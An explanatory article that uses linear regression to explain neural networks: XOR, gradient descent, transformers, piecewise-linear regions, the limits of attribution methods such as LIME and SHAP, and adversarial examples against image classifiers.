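# Deep learning and linear regression: why networks predict well and what engineers still do not understand

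## What a neural network shares with linear regression

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Engineers train it by running it on examples with known answers while an algorithm changes the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs come close to those answers. Deep learning is the study and use of networks with many layers. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write text and code.

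Linear regression is an older and simpler way to predict a number than a neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Statisticians have used it for two centuries and know in detail when it works. A neural network consists mostly of the same operation, repeated millions or billions of times, with one small extra step between the sums. On images or language, that step makes the network a far better predictor than a single regression on the same raw inputs, but it also means that much of the theory that explains regression doesn't apply. Engineers can look up every weight in a network, but they cannot fully explain why training produces such accurate models or what a trained model does with its inputs.

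### A regression on four flats

Suppose an estate agent has sold four flats and wants to predict the price of the next one from its floor area and its distance from the station.

| Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Price (thousands) | Prediction | Price minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 210 | 205 | +5 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 155 | −5 |
| 100 | 1 | 310 | 315 | −5 |
| 100 | 3 | 270 | 265 | +5 |

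A linear regression predicts the price as b + w₁ × area + w₂ × distance, and fitting it means choosing the three numbers b, w₁ and w₂. The usual criterion is squared error: take the gap between the actual and the predicted price of each flat, square it, and average over the flats. For these four sales the choice with the lowest average is

price = 120 + 2.2 × area − 25 × distance

Each prediction misses by 5, so the mean squared error is 25, and no other three numbers give a lower error. Calculus turns the problem of minimizing this error into three equations with three unknowns (the "normal equations"), which a computer or a person can solve exactly, without a search.

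The coefficients also explain the model's predictions. At a given distance, each extra square metre adds 2,200 to the predicted price. At a given area, each extra kilometre subtracts 25,000. If a client asks why the model predicts 246,000 for an 80-square-metre flat two kilometres out, the complete answer is that it starts at 120,000, adds 176,000 for the area and subtracts 50,000 for the distance. The same three coefficients determine the prediction for every other flat, including flats that haven't been built. But they explain only how the formula works, and four sales cannot establish whether a new station would really raise prices nearby.

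The errors in the last column arise because distance lowers the price of small flats more than that of large ones. The small flat two kilometres further out sold for 60,000 less than the nearer one, while the difference between the large flats was 40,000. The regression has a single weight for distance, so it subtracts 50,000 in both cases and misses every price by 5,000. A weighted sum cannot express an interaction between two inputs, where the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, calls this the obvious defect of linear models.

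### The neuron: a weighted sum and a bend

A neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. Before the nonlinear function is applied, the neuron is a linear regression, with the same formula and the same kind of coefficients.

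The neuron then applies a nonlinearity, also called an activation function, to the sum. A common and simple choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU turns 0.87 into 0.87. If the bias had been −1, the sum would have been −0.63 and ReLU would have turned it into 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. The graph of ReLU is flat for negative sums and rises in a straight line for positive sums, with a corner at zero.

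Jurafsky and Martin's example uses a different bend, the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, also lists GELU and Swish, smooth functions similar to ReLU that often give better accuracy. The choice affects how well a network trains, but any of these bends stops the output from being a plain weighted sum of the inputs.

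Neural networks get their biological name from the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described a simplified nerve cell as a device that switches on when its input passes a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin note that modern language processing no longer draws on that inspiration.

A layer is a row of neurons that all take the same inputs, each with weights of its own. If the matrix W holds all their weights, the vector b their biases and the vector x the inputs, then the layer's activations are

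h = ReLU(Wx + b)

with the bend acting on each entry separately. The next layer takes h as its input. Layers between the input and the output carry the name "hidden" for a plain reason. The training examples give the right value for the output and no values at all for the neurons in between, so whatever those neurons come to compute is a by-product of pushing the output towards the right answers.

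### Why stacking sums achieves nothing without the bend

One might expect depth alone to add something, since two layers have more weights than one. A line of algebra shows otherwise. Let one layer of pure weighted sums feed another:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single weighted sum with weights W₂W₁ and constant W₂b₁ + b₂. With ordinary numbers, "double it and add 1" followed by "triple it and subtract 4" is the same as "multiply by 6 and subtract 1". This argument applies to any number of layers, so even a hundred-layer network without bends can be rewritten as a linear regression.

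A stack of linear layers can even do less than a single linear layer. If a middle layer has only one unit, everything after it depends on one number, so the stack cannot produce two outputs that vary independently, which a single layer can do.

### XOR in full

The smallest task that separates a regression from a network is XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR isolates the interaction between the inputs, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single perceptron, an early neuron that outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR with any weights. If the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them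 from the other two.

Linear regression does no better here than predicting a constant. When x₁ is 0, the correct answers are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. When x₁ is 1, they are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. Since changing x₁ doesn't change the average answer, its best weight is zero, and the same is true of x₂. That leaves only the constant term, which is best set to the average answer. The regression therefore predicts 0.5 for every input, with a mean squared error of 0.25.

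Two ReLU neurons are enough to get every case right. The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Network's output | Best linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network can solve this problem, which a regression cannot, because ReLU sets one negative number to zero. Without ReLU, the formula would be (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂, a plain weighted sum. That sum gives the right answer for three of the four inputs and fails only at (0, 0), where it gives 2 instead of 0. At that input, the second neuron's sum is −1. ReLU replaces it with 0, which makes the output 0.

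The network's last step, h₁ − 2h₂, has no bend in it, so it is an ordinary linear regression whose inputs are the two hidden activations instead of x₁ and x₂. The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, (1, 0), in these new coordinates, which makes the task easy for a weighted sum.

The estate agent's problem has the same form. If x₁ is 1 for the large flats and x₂ is 1 for the distant ones, the errors in the first table equal 5 − 10 × XOR. With the two neurons added, the regression would reproduce all four prices exactly.

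XOR does not require a neural network. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Grosse and Ba add the product x₁x₂ to the inputs as a third column, which lets the linear model x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ fit XOR exactly. They also point out that good extra columns can be hard to pick. A thousand inputs give 499,500 possible pairs and some 166 million triples, and for the pixels of a photograph it is not obvious that products are the right columns to try. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, before deep learning, different specialists spent decades designing such columns for speech and for vision, and little of the work carried over from one field to the other. In a neural network, the hidden layers compute the columns, using weights set by training instead of a specialist's choices.

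### Loss and gradient descent

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote down the XOR weights by hand, but a network with a billion weights needs a procedure to find them. The procedure starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. The mean squared error for the flats is a loss. For models that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, so a probability of 0.74 gives a loss of 0.30 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

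Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight it works out how fast the loss would change if that weight grew slightly (the gradient) and then moves the weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A model with one weight makes the prediction w × x, and it is trained on one example, x = 2, with the right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves w to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the squared error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer and closer to 3.

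In a deep network, an early weight affects the loss only through the layers above it. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and multiplying the rates of change backwards through the layers, to compute the gradient of every weight efficiently and exactly. This multiplication is one reason ReLU replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers shrink the gradient by a factor of at least about a million, ignoring the effect of the weights. ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever its input is positive, so it does not shrink the gradient there.

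So far, a network trains just as a regression could, since people do fit regressions by gradient descent when the data are very large. The difference is the shape of the loss. For the four flats, a plot of the loss against the three coefficients is a bowl with one lowest point, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. A network's loss does not have this shape. *Deep Feedforward Networks* states that gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to find the best weights, and that the result depends on the starting weights. Engineers start with small random numbers. If both hidden neurons of the XOR network started with identical incoming and outgoing weights, every step would change them by the same amount and they would stay identical. Even on XOR, gradient descent would usually find weights less tidy than the whole numbers in the formula above,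 because other sets of weights compute the same function and the loss is no lower for the ones that are easy to read.

### Training data, test data and generalisation

Engineers minimise the loss on the training examples in order to predict new ones. The estate agent already knows what the four flats sold for and wants the price of the fifth. Generalisation is accurate prediction on data the model was not trained on, and engineers measure it by holding some examples back as test data. The generalisation gap is the error on the test data minus the error on the training data. When the gap is large, the model has overfitted.

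The flats show how this happens. Suppose the misses of 5 come only from haggling on the day of sale. The regression with three coefficients can't fit the haggling. Adding a fourth column, area multiplied by distance, gives the regression four coefficients, which can match the four prices exactly, so the training error falls to zero. But for a flat of 150 square metres, five kilometres out, the original regression predicts 325,000 and the new one predicts 370,000. The new regression has fitted a few thousand's worth of haggling as a combined effect of area and distance, then extrapolated that effect to a large, distant flat. If the effect is real, the second prediction is better, but the training data alone can't show whether it is.

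For linear models, classical statistics traditionally advises using few coefficients. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, enough to fit even random labels, yet they still predict well on new data. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the theory of linear models as comprehensive, but calls the reason some design choices improve generalisation in deep networks "for the most part a massive open question".

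### The transformer in outline

Large language models are transformers, networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which had 512 entries in the original 2017 design. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. The layers are grouped into blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the number of blocks at 12 to 96 or more. Attention carries information between positions in the text. It adds to the stream at each position a weighted sum of vectors computed from that position and the earlier ones, with larger weights where the vectors match better. In a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because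 it", large weights on "chicken" and "road" bring information about both to the position of "it". The MLP layer then processes each position separately. It is the kind of network described above, with weighted sums, a bend, and weighted sums again, and it had 2,048 neurons in the original design. After the last block, another matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

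Much of a transformer's computation is linear. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that each layer reads from the residual stream through a weighted sum and adds its output back through another. In a transformer with no layers between the embedding table at the start and the unembedding matrix at the end, the two multiply together into one matrix, just as stacked weighted sums collapse into one. Such a model can at best reflect which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything else a language model does depends on the layers in between. These contain the nonlinear functions of the MLPs and attention weights that the model computes afresh for each text, whereas the weights of a regression stay fixed after fitting.

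### Three things an engineer might understand

People who say that nobody understands neural networks and people who reply that it is all just matrix multiplication are often talking about different kinds of understanding. An engineer might understand the procedure for making a model, why that procedure produces accurate models, or what a particular finished model computes.

Anyone who trains a neural network knows the full procedure. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list its parts as an architecture, a dataset, an objective to minimise, and a rule for updating the weights from their starting values. They write that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden". An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and few objects in science are so open to measurement. The procedure can also fit in a short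 program. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Karpathy (2026), trains and runs a small language model of the GPT family, a line of transformers, in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. Commercial systems add an enormous amount of engineering for speed and scale, which Karpathy describes as "just efficiency".

Knowing how a network is trained does not explain why it predicts well. Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory is coming, but they say that engineers found most of today's training methods by trial and error, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that no unified framework explains why networks perform as well as they do. They attribute the difficulty to complex interactions among architecture, data and update rule, which are hard to follow even when each part is fully visible. For the four flats, a statistician can prove that the fitted coefficients are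 the best available and, under stated assumptions about the noise, calculate how far off they are likely to be, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model.

Reading a trained model's weights shows what it computes only when there are few of them. If a linear regression predicts the price of a flat with three coefficients, anyone can see how each one affects the prediction. A language model has billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Researchers can study parts of such a model, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper on networks with most of their connections removed, opens by acknowledging that people understand little about the networks in use.

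Progress on one of these open questions does not necessarily bring progress on the other. A reader can understand the XOR network completely by working out what each weight does and checking all four inputs by hand. But this is not enough to determine whether gradient descent would have found those weights, or how a larger network would do on examples outside its training data. Similarly, a theory could accurately predict a language model's test error without identifying any neuron that helps it choose between "chicken" and "road".

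## How a network applies a different linear formula to each input

A linear regression applies the same coefficients to every flat. A ReLU network has an exact linear formula for each input, but the formula changes when the input moves far enough to switch some neuron on or off. An engineer can use this formula to explain a prediction the way the estate agent explains a price, by listing what each input contributed, and several widely used methods produce such lists. Whether users can trust these lists depends on how much the input can change before the formula does, and on what they want to know.

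### One formula for each set of active neurons

A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off when ReLU sets the sum to zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, ReLU only multiplies each sum by 1 or by 0, so the layers collapse into one weighted sum, as they do in a network without bends. If D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, then

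W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The XOR network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has three such formulas:

| Value of x₁ + x₂ | Neurons on | Formula | Coefficient of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | one | x₁ + x₂ | +1 |
| above 1 | both | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | −1 |

At (0.3, 0.2), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.6. At (1, 1), the same change lowers the output from 0 to −0.1. So whether increasing x₁ raises or lowers the output depends on the input.

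Mathematicians call a function of this kind piecewise linear. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation pattern as the list of which neurons are on and which are off. They show that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The function's value does not jump where two regions meet. In the XOR network, for example, the formulas on either side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 both give 1 on that line.

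### What universal approximation promises

A network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, provided the layer has enough neurons. This is the universal approximation theorem, from 1989. The reason is easy to see with a single input. Each ReLU neuron lets the graph change slope at one place, so ten neurons can produce a broken line of ten pieces that stays within 0.0025 of the curve x² from 0 to 1.

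The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and results of this type "focus only on existence" (*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, 2026). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that the theorem leaves open whether a training algorithm will find those weights. The theorem also leaves out the data. A network can approximate the function that predicts house prices correctly, but it can equally well approximate one that matches the four known sales and is absurd everywhere else, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second.

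In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) describe the single hidden layer that the theorem needs as "huge". Ten pieces are enough for a simple curve with one input, but a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Dividing each pixel's range into ten steps produces 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many for any network to fit one at a time.

The universal approximation theorem cannot explain why networks predict better than regressions, because a linear regression can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range if it includes enough powers and products of the inputs as extra columns.

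### How many formulas a network has

Counting the linear pieces was an early attempt to explain what depth adds. The XOR network shows how layers multiply them. As s = x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so s = 0.4 and s = 1.6 produce the same output. Montúfar and colleagues compare this to folding a sheet of paper. The next layer then does the same thing to both halves. If an engineer doubles the output and feeds it into another copy of the same two neurons, the graph has two peaks and four pieces. Each further copy added this way doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies, with 20 neurons in all, produce 1,024. Twenty neurons in a single hidden layer could produce at most 21.

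Montúfar and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with the number of neurons in each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example in which L layers of four neurons produce 4^L regions. A network with N neurons can have at most 2^N regions, since each neuron is either on or off. These counts somewhat overstate the network's flexibility. Regions made by folding are copies of a few originals, and they can't be adjusted separately because the network has far fewer weights than regions.

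Reaching the exponential counts also requires carefully chosen weights, which training doesn't seem to find. Hanin and Rolnick showed that, under mild conditions, a network with random starting weights, N neurons and d inputs has on average roughly N^d/d! regions or fewer, however many layers it has. For 96 neurons in three layers and two inputs, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608, whereas the ceiling of 2⁹⁶ is about 8 × 10²⁸. They then trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task that benefits from many regions, and the number of regions rose by only a small factor. In their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons.

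They argue that a neuron can add many boundaries only if its sum crosses zero repeatedly as the input changes. This requires very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights, which are unlikely at the start of training and hard for gradient descent to reach. They suggest that depth may help mainly by making networks easier to train, and less by enlarging the set of functions they can compute. This weakens the popular argument that deep networks work because they have exponentially many pieces.

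"Surprisingly few" could still be a very large number. With 784 inputs, the bound allows all 2⁹⁶ patterns even for the 96-neuron network. An image classifier has too many formulas to print, unlike the XOR network with its three, so the practical alternative is to look at the one formula that applies to a given input.

### Language models at a single input

Large language models are not piecewise linear, because they use smooth activation functions such as Swish and GELU, their normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its spread, and their attention weights depend on the text. Even so, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, wrote the output vector of several language models as a weighted sum of the input token vectors. For a particular text, Golden froze the nonlinear terms at the values they had on that text: the variance in each normalisation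 layer, the nonlinear factor in each activation function (called the gate), and the softmax attention weights. The remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants, so the whole model reduces to one matrix for each input token.

Golden checked this on models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrices also seem to contain meaningful structure. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the later layers' matrices correspond to tokens such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "Golden". In a few pilot trials, Golden used a matrix computed from one phrase about the Golden Gate to make models mention the bridge in unrelated sentences.

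One drawback of the formula as an explanation is its size. For Llama 3.2 3B, a fairly small model, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million coefficients, although a few directions account for most of the matrix's effect.

The more basic drawback is that Golden's coefficients apply to a single text, and Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance away. The coefficients reproduce the output for that text, but they aren't slopes, so they can mispredict how the output responds to even the smallest change in the input. For example, Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives the formula 0.88x, which has the right output at x = 2 but a slope of 0.88. The true slope there is 1.09, because the sigmoid rises with x too. In a ReLU network, the local coefficients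 give both the output and its response to small changes.

### From local coefficients to explanations

The local coefficients of a ReLU network are the gradient of its output with respect to its inputs, and backpropagation can compute them in one pass. Each coefficient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one input. To estimate how much that input contributed, engineers often multiply the coefficient by the input's value, a method called gradient times input. For the 80-square-metre flat two kilometres out, this gives 176,000 for the area and −50,000 for the distance, the same as the estate agent's explanation.

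For the XOR network at (1, 1), gradient times input gives −1 for each input, and the constant in the local formula is 2. These add up to the network's output, 0. Setting both inputs to 0 in the local formula gives 2, but the network outputs 0 at (0, 0), because the formula applies only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. This problem cannot occur in a regression, where one formula covers every input.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gets local coefficients without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression usually has few nonzero coefficients, and LIME presents these as the explanation of the model's output for that input.

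Suppose someone wants to explain the XOR network's output at (0.6, 0.2). LIME would normally vary both inputs, but the arithmetic is shorter with x₂ held at 0.2:

| x₁ | Network's output | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/16 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1/16 |

The weighted regression gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.75. The true local coefficient is 1, and the copy at x₁ = 1.0 pulls the estimate down because it lies on the far side of the fold. If all five copies had equal weight, the coefficient would be 0.53, and without the two distant copies it would be exactly 1. Each coefficient is correct for a neighbourhood of a different size, and LIME's user has to choose the size, often without knowing where the folds are.

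In 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts could use LIME explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and to improve an untrustworthy text classifier by removing misleading words. So an imperfect local regression can still expose a major fault, such as reliance on irrelevant words.

### Why SHAP answers a different question

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each input a number but uses a method from game theory. It treats the inputs as players on a team, adds them one at a time, records how much the output changes with each addition, and averages those changes over all possible orders. Inputs that haven't been added yet take values from a baseline, often the training data. These numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average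 prediction over the baseline.

With the four flat sales as the baseline, the average prediction is 235,000. The 80-square-metre flat is 5 square metres larger than average and at the average distance from the station, so SHAP attributes +11,000 to its area and nothing to its distance. Gradient times input gave 176,000 and −50,000 for the same flat, using the same regression and the same prediction of 246,000. The results differ because gradient times input compares the flat with one of zero area at the station door, while SHAP compares it with a typical flat.

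Averaging over every order takes too long when there are many inputs, so SHAP software estimates the average. One common estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to perturbed inputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes it as linear LIME with Shapley values. Kernel SHAP takes its weights from game theory, whereas LIME bases its weights on distance from the original input.

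The averaging can hide an input's effect, as it does with XOR. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), changing x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ changes raises the output from 0 to 1, while changing it after x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0. These effects average to zero, as do those of x₂. SHAP therefore assigns no contribution to either input, although changing either one from 1 to 0 would move the output from 0 to 1.

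Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

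The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input, such as an output that rises with x₁, and any attribution for x₁, a moderately flexible class of models, such as ReLU networks, contains a model with both. To build this model, one keeps the function fixed near the input and reshapes it further away until the attribution equals the chosen number. A SHAP value of +3 is thus compatible with an output that rises, falls or stays flat when x₁ increases. A user who knows only the SHAP value can't be sure of predicting whether the output rises any better than a coin toss would.

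Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether these difficulties also arise in networks trained on real data. They used eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and trained ten networks on each. They checked whether the attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was clearly better than chance on images. The networks were small, but nothing about larger ones suggests that they would be easier to summarise.

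SHAP is still a valid way to divide the difference from a baseline fairly among the inputs, but it can mislead someone who reads the result as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed. To predict that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know if a higher income would help can enter a higher income. This method is reliable but can take many runs. They estimate that detecting whether a reasonably smooth model responds to any of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of the sensitive cases with no false alarms.

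Linear regression also has an attribution problem when inputs are correlated. If the estate agent records each flat's area in both square metres and square feet, many regressions fit equally well. One may put all the weight on square metres and another all the weight on square feet, so they rank the two inputs in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A network that takes in thousands of correlated pixels has the same problem, and it also has a different formula in each region.

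### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a picture of the attributions, with the important pixels highlighted. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. The researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from.

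Maps of the plain gradient changed when layers were given random weights, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers had random weights. The maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of their attributions became scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the photographed bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the photograph's pixels, which tends to leave a picture of the bird whatever the pixels are multiplied by.

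These results concern image classifiers from 2018. The test also has a weakness, which is that its outcome depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test, highlighting the correct object when applied to the trained network. For a photograph of a single bird, a good map and a useless one may both show the bird.

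Researchers have since raised the same concern about methods other than saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the standard analysis ran thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from AI, where attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

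One of its experiments uses BERT, a language model from 2018, and probes, which are small linear models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Here the probes were trained to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. They did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well. Researchers might once have reported the first result as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer. A random network still passes on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and those words are often enough to reveal its sentiment.

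The remedy it proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can require fairly little computation. The paper calls passing it "a low bar" and recommends that researchers also report how uncertain an explanation is, what question it answers, and whether a different explanation would fit just as well. The LIME coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.53 show why, since each looks precise on its own and only comparing them reveals how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

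More data won't always settle which explanation is right. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either part alone doesn't change the output, so one test suggests that the output depends only on A, and the other suggests that it depends only on B. An experimenter can show that both parts matter by keeping the input at 0 and forcing each part to 1 in turn, since the output becomes 1 both times. This experiment is easy to think of in a toy example, but in a large network, researchers often don't know which intervention would separate the competing explanations.

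### Adversarial examples

An accurate image classifier can mislabel an image with high confidence after a change too small for a person to notice. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks make these errors because they are too linear, while earlier explanations were based on the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a single weighted sum. Let an attacker change each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the total rises by

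ε × m × n

With 100,000 inputs and weights that average 0.01 in size, changing every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum adds 10 to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.03. With two inputs, as in the flats example, an attacker gains almost nothing. The weakness comes from having many inputs that can each change without anyone noticing.

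To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in place of a linear formula's weights. With a single gradient calculation, they moved each pixel a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss. The attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression (a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding adversarial examples to the training data reduced that network's error rate on altered images to 17.9%.

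The linear explanation is exact for the logistic regression but only part of the answer for networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the exact linear regions between images and their altered versions and found that the two usually lay in different regions. Moving in the direction of the attack also crossed more boundaries than moving in a random direction. A single local formula therefore does not cover the whole attack, which refutes the strict version of Goodfellow's account. However, a function can change slope many times and still rise over most of the distance, and small changes that all push the output the same way still add up.

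The linear argument also doesn't explain why networks have weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed this to "non-robust features" in the data, such as faint patterns in photographs that help to tell cats from dogs but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

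"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with a training set that looked mislabelled. The researchers took an image of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this across the whole dataset, choosing the target labels at random in one version, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The visible dogs could not have taught it what cats look like, so the imperceptible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats. In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was considerably harder to fool.

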